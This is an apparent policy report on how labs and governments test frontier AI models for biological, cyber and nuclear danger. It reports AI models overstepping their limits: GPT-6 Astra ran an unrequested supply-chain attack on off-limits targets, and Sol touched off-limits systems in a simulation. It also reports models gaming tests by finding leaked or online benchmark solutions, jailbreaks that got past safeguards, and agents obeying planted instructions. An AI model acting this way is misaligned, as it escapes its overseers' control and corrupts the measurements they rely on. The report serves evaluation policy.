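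In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a series of tasks in a physical laboratory that together stand in for work with viruses. In the group with language models, 5.2% (4 of 77) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (5 of 76) in the group with only the internet.

The models made no detectable difference to the main result, but so few people succeeded that the trial could have detected only a very large difference. For the difference to pass a standard significance test, about 14 people in the model group would have had to finish, nearly three times the rate in the other group. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant either. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on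 a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from roughly 0.7 to 2.6. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

The trial is a strong reason not to treat exam scores as measures of danger. It ran in the summer of 2025, when the best models already outscored most virologists on the VCT, yet almost none of the volunteers finished the laboratory sequence with the models' help. It is uncertain whether that still holds, because the models are now more than a year old and a determined group would have more time and practice than the volunteers did. OpenAI says further laboratory studies may change its conclusion that Astra should count as High in biology. However, the labs will probably have released stronger models by the time anyone finishes such a study.

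### Cyber tests

Cyber testers have an easier job in one respect, because breaking into a sealed-off computer takes the same skills as breaking into any other, and software can check whether the attack worked.

The oldest type of cyber test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into or decode something to find a hidden piece of text. These puzzles are easy to run and mark, but each has a known solution, often depends on one trick, and has no defender watching. Cybench, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, collects 40 of them from professional competitions. The first models they tested could solve only puzzles that the fastest human teams had finished in 11 minutes or less.

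Anthropic reported Cybench results for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. In February 2026 it said Opus 4.6 had saturated the benchmark, and by September Cybench was no longer on its list of cyber tests. OpenAI retired its own capture-the-flag set and another benchmark, CVE-Bench, because they were saturated too.

The labs now test models on flaws in real software, and some of these tests measure whether a model can find them. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Since the flaws are public, a model may have read about some of them in training.

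Other tests measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, called an exploit. Anthropic and OpenAI both use two of these tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. OpenAI considers ExploitBench harder because its targets have more defences, but GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and only 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

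The scoring rules explain at least part of this. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, all in V8. The model gets five attempts at each and earns partial credit for 16 intermediate steps. If one attempt takes full control, the flaw counts as completely solved. ExploitGym has 869 challenges, including some in the Linux kernel, and gives no partial credit. A judge also checks that the model used the intended flaw. Under that rule, Astra would have earned nothing on the V8 challenge where it used a flaw it remembered instead of the intended one.

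Models can already solve nearly all the challenges in some newer tests. SRE-Bench, which OpenAI added to its system card in September, measures whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges when it had four attempts at each. On Sandbox Bench, a private set of 22 targets based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, Astra broke 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol broke 1.

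OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 flaws in browser software, could not trace causes accurately enough, which limited how high scores could go. OpenAI replaced the grader with another AI agent and reported the problem to the maintainer.

Searching for unknown flaws avoids the problem of memorized answers. Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 new flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high-severity, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. But nobody knows how many flaws there were in total, so the percentage found can't be calculated. Once Mozilla has fixed these flaws, another lab can't repeat the test under the same conditions.

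Test results depend as much on the amount of effort as on the target. Irregular, a security company that tests models for labs, tried Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, without public internet access. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts did see Astra break hardened targets. They gave it web access and up to 64 subagents, and the browser attack took 29 hours. They then realised that the browser build lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. Both results can be right, but OpenAI's Critical threshold is about hardened targets, so a reader with only Irregular's results might have doubted the rating.

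Simulated networks, such as the UK AISI's cyber range, are the most realistic of the common cyber tests because the model has to link many steps. They take much longer to build than puzzles, and many have no defenders who respond. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios, but its average success rate was 59%. The average matters more for an attacker who must not set off an alarm. In a separate set of short exercises, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time at evasion.

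### Chemical and nuclear weapons

Chemistry gets much less attention than biology. OpenAI concentrates on biological tests because it considers the possible harm greater, and it uses the results to rate biology and chemistry together. A model could therefore be unusually good at chemistry without the scores showing it. Some developers assess chemistry separately. Reflection, which releases models for anyone to download, has a section on chemical weapons in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

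The labs report almost no tests of nuclear weapons capabilities. Anthropic's 2025 system card had a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the tests it reported in detail were about biology. By September 2026 the section was called "CB evaluations" (chemical and biological). OpenAI lists no nuclear test among Astra's preparedness evaluations. The most likely reason is the secrecy around nuclear weapon design.

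### Which tests do the labs share?

The table lists tests from recent system cards. Anthropic's and OpenAI's entries date from 2026 unless marked otherwise. Google DeepMind's entries come from its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, and the company may have changed its tests since then.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared by two or more labs** | | | |
| SecureBio's virology questions | VCT (2025) | VCT | Single-answer version |
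| LAB-Bench | Yes (2025) | 108 protocol questions, rewritten | Yes |
| AAV packaging prediction | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| ExploitBench | Yes | Yes, plus a private set of newer flaws | Not listed |
| ExploitGym | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| **Listed by one lab** | | | |
| WMDP | Not listed | Not listed | Biology and chemistry questions |
| RNA sequence design | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and CVE Rediscovery | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
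| TroubleshootingBench and the tacit-knowledge questions | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Three biology tests on unpublished experiments | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| SEC-bench Pro and SRE-Bench | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Sandbox Bench | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| In-house cyber challenges | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

Some tests that only one lab lists, such as WMDP, SEC-bench Pro and SRE-Bench, are public, so any lab could run them. Access to the VCT is more limited. Major labs share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as Anthropic noted in its card for Opus 4.5.

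Labs that report the same test by name may not have run the same questions. Reflection ran only the VCT questions without images, and OpenAI's version of the LAB-Bench protocol questions is harder than the original. Private tests also often matter most to a decision. For example, OpenAI used a private set of recent V8 flaws as part of its evidence for rating Astra Critical.

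## What do governments run today, and how much of it do they share with the labs?

Government testers and labs run many of the same public tests, sometimes with the same software. They have much less in common in how they interpret the scores. The published government results include no threshold for action, and the one threshold American officials have set, for cyber abilities, is secret.

### The joint tests of 2024

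The American and British institutes published their first joint results in November 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) describes tests of a model that Anthropic released on 22 October. The institutes worked fairly independently, running "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The tests covered biology, cyber, software development and safeguards, but only the American biology results became public.

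The institutes compared Claude with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Each institute ran its tests on all the models itself, so readers could compare the two companies' models directly, which is hard to do from their separate system cards.

For cyber, the US team used Cybench, the set of 40 public hacking puzzles. Claude solved 32.5% and o1-preview solved 35%, a difference of one puzzle. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) followed in December and covered biology, cyber and software development. It found that o1 solved 45% of the Cybench puzzles, including three in cryptography that no comparison model had solved.

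With bioinformatics software, Claude did much better on biology tasks and matched human experts on some of them. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called this result worrying in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. Testers also got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases, using publicly available jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering).

The US team used another language model to grade the safeguard tests. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) included the grader's prompt in an appendix to their technical report, so a lab could copy the scoring method as well as the public tasks.

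Neither institute said what score would make a model too dangerous to release. The *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI's published case for releasing o1, mentions that the two institutes had tested a version of the model but leaves out what they found.

### Inspect, a harness that anyone can use

In May 2024, UK AISI released its harness, Inspect, as open-source software. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset is a list of problems, usually with the correct answers. The solver controls how the model works on each problem, and can ask it once or let it use tools for hours. The scorer marks the result.

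For a hacking puzzle, the dataset would contain the instructions, the hidden text the model has to find and the set-up of a vulnerable computer. Inspect starts that computer in an isolated environment. The solver keeps passing the model's commands to the computer and returning the output until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. The scorer checks whether the answer matches the hidden text. The tester can switch to another company's model by changing only the model's name.

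The American agency CAISI used Inspect, which is British software, for its 2026 reports. It ran the models with a ready-made solver called ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), in which the model alternates between thinking and using tools. METR moved its tests to Inspect in January 2026. The public library of Inspect tests also includes hacking challenges from Google DeepMind and a set of science problems from OpenAI called FrontierScience, which CAISI ran in Inspect this year.

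Testers choose the solver and budget in Inspect, so CAISI has tried to match the original conditions when it borrows a test. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench, a test that Anthropic and OpenAI also use, which covers flaws in Chrome's V8 software. It adjusted the ReAct solver to match the official version closely and allowed 300 messages per task.

Another weakness of borrowed tasks is that the model may be able to find the answers. CAISI found that models had searched the internet for Cybench solutions and walkthroughs. In another case, its staff had accidentally left a solution in a configuration file, and the models found it. A government that uses a lab's tasks therefore still has to read the records of what the model did, because the model may have found a correct answer without solving the task.

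### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI's detailed published reports are mostly about Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan required it to evaluate these models and publish the results. The reports are the best public source on CAISI's methods, although CAISI wrote them to assess competition with China as well as the models' dangers.

The first report came out on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including some public ones and others that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

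The differences in safeguards were much larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The scores favour the American models, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates". But a weaker model could still be easier to misuse, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without outside filters.

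In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Other evaluators could also run all eight of the capability benchmarks. On Cybench, Kimi scored 40%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On one set of mathematics problems, Kimi scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5. CAISI concluded that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

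By the time CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it had added tests that were harder to prepare for. The table lists six of the nine benchmarks CAISI (2026) used.

| Benchmark | Availability | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
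| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from a subset |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Seen by few outsiders | 79% | 63% | 46% |

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 appeared to be about two months behind the best American models. CAISI, which said it had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, put the gap at about eight months. V4 did poorly on two of the tests it couldn't have seen, which would fit with leaked answers having raised DeepSeek's scores. But it also did poorly on the public hacking puzzles, so at least part of the gap probably comes from the kind of task, since V4 was weaker at long jobs with tools than at exam questions.

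CAISI combined these scores into one measure using item response theory, a method for rating students and exam questions together. Each model gets an ability score, θ, and each task gets a difficulty score, δ. A model's chance of success on a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts the difference into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is one half.

On CAISI's published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds would be about 14 times as high. On tasks that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

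A single score is convenient for measuring who is ahead, but it gives mathematics as much weight as hacking. In its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI also calculated a separate cyber score, which is more useful to someone defending a network. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about level with a model from December 2025, but in cyber it was about level with one from February 2026.

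In that report, CAISI relied heavily on capability tests from labs and universities. OpenAI had developed FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had built ExploitBench. CAISI also used PortBench, a private test it had written itself.

CAISI also used some of the developers' elicitation methods. It adopted Z.ai's recommended prompt for GLM-5.2 because the prompt raised the model's mathematics scores by 5–10%. Staff then reproduced two of Z.ai's reported results to check that they had set the model up correctly. This seems a sensible way to use a lab's work, because a set-up error could otherwise look like a weakness in the model.

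The safeguard tests were less complete. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require the same kind of skill without stating a malicious purpose. In biology, CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. So a model that confidently invented a useless procedure could score as badly as one that gave a working procedure.

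None of the reports applies a lab's capability threshold, although doing so would sometimes be informative. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 similar in ability to GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High in biology at its release in August 2025. If V4 matched GPT-5 in biology specifically, OpenAI's policy would have called for strong safeguards on a model that DeepSeek let anyone download. But CAISI's comparison tested science only with general questions, so its results can't show whether V4 would reach that threshold.

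### The Last Ones

"The Last Ones" is a cyber range that UK AISI uses to test whether a model can carry out a long attack alone. It simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, ending with the theft of data. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete all the steps.

In UK AISI's tests of April and May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, a later checkpoint (a version saved later in its development) in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the two versions of Mythos could be chance.

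In July, the American centre joined UK AISI in testing Kimi K3, another Moonshot AI model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models.

A model that reaches step 17 of 32 has probably done less than half the work of the attack, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The number of complete attacks is easier to interpret, but it doesn't distinguish a model that fails at the last step from one that never gets started.

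The range is also easier to attack than a well-run company network. It has no defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Its builders also included a route to the end, which a real network may not have. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

The same assessment included ExploitBench, so it combined a public test that the labs use with a private one that the government controls. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not take full control of the target program using any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so with 20 on average. Both tests put K3 well behind the leaders, which is more convincing than either result alone.

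Small changes in set-up may affect scores even within one office, though. The assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's report two weeks earlier gave it 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The difference is too small to change the ranking, but it could decide whether a model meets a fixed pass mark.

### The British test of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, UK AISI reported on its pre-release tests of a version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In a simulated network, Astra sometimes carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that the real target relies on). Nobody had asked for this attack, and its targets were outside the permitted area. Astra completed it in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

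OpenAI found nearly the opposite. In its simulation of the Hugging Face incident, Astra left off-limits systems alone and Sol often did not. A reader would think Astra was much better than Sol at staying within its limits if they had only OpenAI's results, and worse if they had only UK AISI's.

Both findings can be true, because the two organisations used different scenarios and UK AISI tested a pre-release version without some of its protections. OpenAI had also designed its simulation around an incident it already knew about, and a developer can fix a known failure without fixing similar ones. This difference in results is perhaps the clearest argument in the public results for governments to write some of their own tasks. If UK AISI had only rerun OpenAI's simulation, it might well have confirmed OpenAI's result and missed the other behaviour.

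### DualChem, a test built with a company

A government can also ask a company that does not build frontier models to write the test. Scale AI and the American centre signed a joint research and development agreement in February 2025. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the first subject. The chemistry test, DualChem, followed in October 2026.

DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level training checked them. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise. DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same procedure could help someone make a useful material or a dangerous one.

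Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered around 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models often disagreed with the experts about how serious a question was. Even when they recognised that an answer could be misused, they usually gave it. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but didn't find that pattern.

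Like other question sets, DualChem measures knowledge rather than uplift, and it has no published score at which an agency should act. Scale's executive said the policy decisions belong to the government.

Scale has kept the questions private, but keeping them private depends on the company as well as the government. In June 2025 Meta, which builds frontier models, bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale. There is no sign that Meta has seen the questions, though an agency that relies on a held-out test would want to know who has access to it.

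### Which layers do governments and labs share?

| Government test | Tasks | Harness | Threshold for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests of 2024 | Partly shared: Cybench is public, other tasks were the institutes' own | The institutes' own set-ups | None published |
| CAISI's reports on Chinese models | Mostly shared, including tests from OpenAI; some private | Inspect in the 2026 reports, open to labs | None published |
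| The Last Ones | Government range, not public | Run by UK AISI and CAISI | None published |
| UK AISI's test of Astra | Government simulation | Run by UK AISI | None published |
| DualChem | Held out; written by Scale with the American centre | Scale ran the first tests | None published |
| Benchmarking under Executive Order 14409 | Classified | Undisclosed | Classified |

Governments and labs most often share tasks that are already public, because neither side has to give anything up. Open harnesses are also easy to share. The labs' capability thresholds are public too, so CAISI or UK AISI could apply them without permission, but in their published reports they measure models' abilities and leave others to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

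### The classified benchmark

The June 2026 executive order goes further than the published tests because section 3(a) requires officials to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.

Under the order as published in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) build the classified benchmark together, with NIST as an adviser. Before making the final determination, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The director doesn't have to consult NIST at that stage, although it is the agency with the most published experience of testing models.

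The wording is somewhat unclear about what the director determines. On a literal reading, the director determines the threshold, but another clause lets developers ask the government whether a particular model meets it. The difference may be small in practice, because whoever sets a secret threshold on secret tests largely decides which models meet it.

Secrecy lets the NSA test models using knowledge of real attacks that it could never put in a public benchmark, but it also means the labs can't run the test themselves beforehand. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria.

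The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A lab might learn its result without learning how the NSA reached it. If the classified result was worse than the lab's own, the lab would have trouble telling whether the NSA had used harder tasks, better elicitation or a lower threshold.

The agencies had until 1 August, a period of 60 days. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary arrangement with developers was ready and that officials would meet industry partners the next day, but gave no details of the arrangement, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as assessments of offensive cyber ability, which matches the order.

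*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the voluntary AI testing framework. It adds that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but still unpublished. The three companies may therefore have seen the rules for taking part without seeing the tests. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House also withheld when companies would start using the framework.

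Little seems to have become public since then, and the civilian centre was still not publishing its research in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). On 3 December, after meeting six companies, the White House issued a statement about a separate accord on the companies' internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year. The auditors would check the companies' own controls, and the reported terms do not give them the NSA's tests or its threshold.

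## Can a government body adopt a lab's framework as it stands?

A government body can adopt parts of a lab's framework as they stand, but not the whole. It can take over the harness almost unchanged, and many of the tasks too if the lab agrees to share them. The thresholds and decision rules transfer badly because a company wrote them to govern its own releases, and they reflect how much risk that company will accept.

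### Which layers transfer?

An evaluation harness works the same way whoever runs it, as CAISI showed when it tested Chinese models with British software. The main obstacle is getting the lab to hand it over. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest reported results, partly because those results depend on internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods. Officials would need those frameworks, and perhaps help from the engineers who wrote them.

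Government testers should also check what the lab's harness records. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies tests of AI agents, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. If testers check only whether the booking is right, they can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

Tasks transfer less reliably, because a lab's own models may have an advantage on the lab's own tests even if nobody has leaked the answers. If engineers see every week which forbidden requests get past a model's safeguards in a particular test, they will fix those failures first, even if they never train the model on the test questions. After a year the model may pass the test easily and still let through forbidden requests that the test doesn't include.

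Thresholds are harder to adopt because a lab and the public have different amounts at stake. Suppose a model has a probability p of contributing to a catastrophe that a month's delay would prevent. If L is the loss from the catastrophe and C is the cost of the delay, the delay is worthwhile when p is greater than the break-even probability, C/L.

In an example with invented numbers, the lab would lose $0.5 billion from the delay and at most $50 billion, its whole value, from the catastrophe, so it would break even at a 1% probability of catastrophe. The public would lose $1 billion from the delay and $500 billion from the catastrophe, so it would break even at 0.2%. At a probability of 0.5%, a lab that considered only its own interests would release the model, although the public would be better off waiting. Labs may well count harm to others too, but a government can't assume that they weigh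 it as the public would.

Some clauses in a lab's framework make sense only for a company with rivals. For example, OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its own safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If a government copied that clause, the least careful developer could lower the standard for everyone.

The labs' thresholds also leave gaps, such as cyberattacks in Anthropic's policy and nuclear weapons in OpenAI's, which officials would have to fill themselves.

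Labs keep changing their policies. Anthropic wrote its first one in September 2023, when language models were essentially chat interfaces, and has rewritten it as models became able to use computers and act over many steps. A government that adopted a lab's policy would have to decide after every revision whether to adopt the new version or keep the old one.

### The case for adoption

Borrowing a lab's tests saves time. Executive Order 14409 allows for up to 30 days of government access before a developer shares a covered model with other trusted partners, and nobody can design and check a new biology test in a month. Outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions because they had too little time, according to Rosen and O'Brien in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of staff views from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy,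 a think tank.

But a government body can also be quick if it builds its tests in advance. UK AISI, which has its own cyber range, released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

A small budget is a stronger argument, at least in the United States. CAISI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, which Mint's *AI oversight* gives as about £66 million. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees at UK AISI. If Transformer is right that this is more than three times CAISI's staff, CAISI has about 30 people and roughly $330,000 a year for each of them, to cover salaries, computing and everything else.

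Congress may give the centre more money. The centre had received $10 million three years in a row, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill that the House science committee approved in June 2026 would double that amount. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

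Borrowed tests would make a small budget go further, but officials would still have to pay for computing, read the records of each run and replace tests that become too easy.

The labs also have people governments struggle to hire. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. A lab's staff know which prompts and tools get the best performance from their own model. But officials can draw on that knowledge without adopting the lab's tests, as CAISI did when it used Z.ai's recommended prompt.

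To check a lab's reported number, officials have to rerun the lab's own test, because a new test can't show that the lab miscounted. But a rerun is a weak check when the number of attempts is small. Suppose a model's true success rate on a cyber task is 30%, as the lab reported. In 20 attempts, officials would see three or fewer successes about 11% of the time, so a result half as high as the lab's wouldn't prove that the lab had made a mistake. Even if the two numbers agreed, the task could still be a poor measure of danger.

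A lab might also want officials to use tests it knows because the government isn't always a neutral judge. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over CAISI. Transformer reported that observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In November AP reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Officials who wanted to punish a company could do so more easily with a secret test than with one whose tasks and scoring both sides had agreed on in advance. That's a good reason to set the rules before testing, but a university or another outside group could write the test just as well as the lab.

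### The case against

A government that relies on a lab's tests depends on the company it is checking. The lab chooses which tests to share and when to update or retire them, so it could leave out those on which its model scores highest. Rishi Sunak, who created UK AISI as prime minister, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

The reply is that CAISI and UK AISI already depend on the labs, because they test unreleased models by agreement. A lab that wants to avoid scrutiny can withhold its model, which leaves the government with nothing to run its own tests on. But if a lab has handed over a test, officials can keep their copy even if relations break down.

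A government body that adopts a lab's tests also adopts their blind spots. UK AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra showed that a separate scenario can reveal behaviour that a developer's simulation misses. In another example, reported by the New York Times, UK AISI staff used their own algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave a recipe for making anthrax. According to the newspaper, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

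Governments miss things too, and the labs run far more tests than any government office. UK AISI's record therefore supports adding government tests more than it supports ignoring the labs' results.

If officials used one lab's framework for every company, that lab's rivals would have good reason to object. If they tested OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models on OpenAI's private tasks, for example, only OpenAI would know the questions in advance. Officials could reduce this advantage by never testing a lab's models on tasks it wrote, but then they would need tasks from several sources.

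Labs may also lack knowledge of real threats. An intelligence agency, for example, might know which systems a hostile state is trying to break into. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that governments have deep expertise in national security areas such as cybersecurity. Much of what a tester needs in biology and cyber is already public, and labs can make up part of the difference by hiring former officials and outside experts, but hiring isn't enough for nuclear weapons.

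### How Anthropic and the NNSA divided the nuclear work

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing or making nuclear weapons is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. People need a clearance and a work-related reason to see it. A weapon design could be secret even if a private person worked it out from public sources, because the definition covers information from any source. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The courts have never settled how far this rule reaches. In 1979 the government obtained an order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

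This makes it very hard for a lab to grade a model's answers on a nuclear test. A biologist can compare a model's advice with published papers and practical experience, but an engineer without a clearance has no reliable way to tell whether a weapon design would work. If it would, the model's answer may be secret. A good test question could also reveal which problems a weapon designer has to solve.

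Anthropic therefore let the government do the testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

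After a year of this testing, NNSA and Anthropic began work on a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. NNSA experts listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build the classifier.

The NNSA and Anthropic then had to find out whether the classifier worked. The NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic's staff therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, a figure reported in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. They ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked the labels. Anthropic refined the classifier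 and repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that it labelled the other 5.2% as benign. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, since missing 5.2% of them produced an overall error rate of 3.8%. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms on those 80, the true false alarm rate could be nearly 4%.

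Harmful nuclear conversations are rare in practice, so even a low false-positive rate can still produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 conversations in a million are harmful and the classifier wrongly flags just 1% of the others. It would catch nine or ten of the harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

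The arrangement worked because each side did what the other couldn't. But the classifier is a safeguard, and its accuracy doesn't measure whether Claude could help design a weapon. Anthropic's account gives the classifier's scores but not the red-teamers' findings on that question.

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other labs could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. But in February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to lift limits on military use of its models, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk.

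MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a judge in California sided with Anthropic over the wider federal restrictions on 27 August, and that an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation on 25 September. The NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, so neither ruling seems to bar it from testing Claude, but it's unclear whether the agency still does. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear weapons, among the subjects of its policy evaluations.

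### Four ways to divide the testing

Outside the nuclear field, officials have more choice about how to divide the work. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What officials could catch | What they could miss | What they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the lab's tests | Mistakes in the lab's results | Dangers the lab didn't test for | The tests, the model and computing power |
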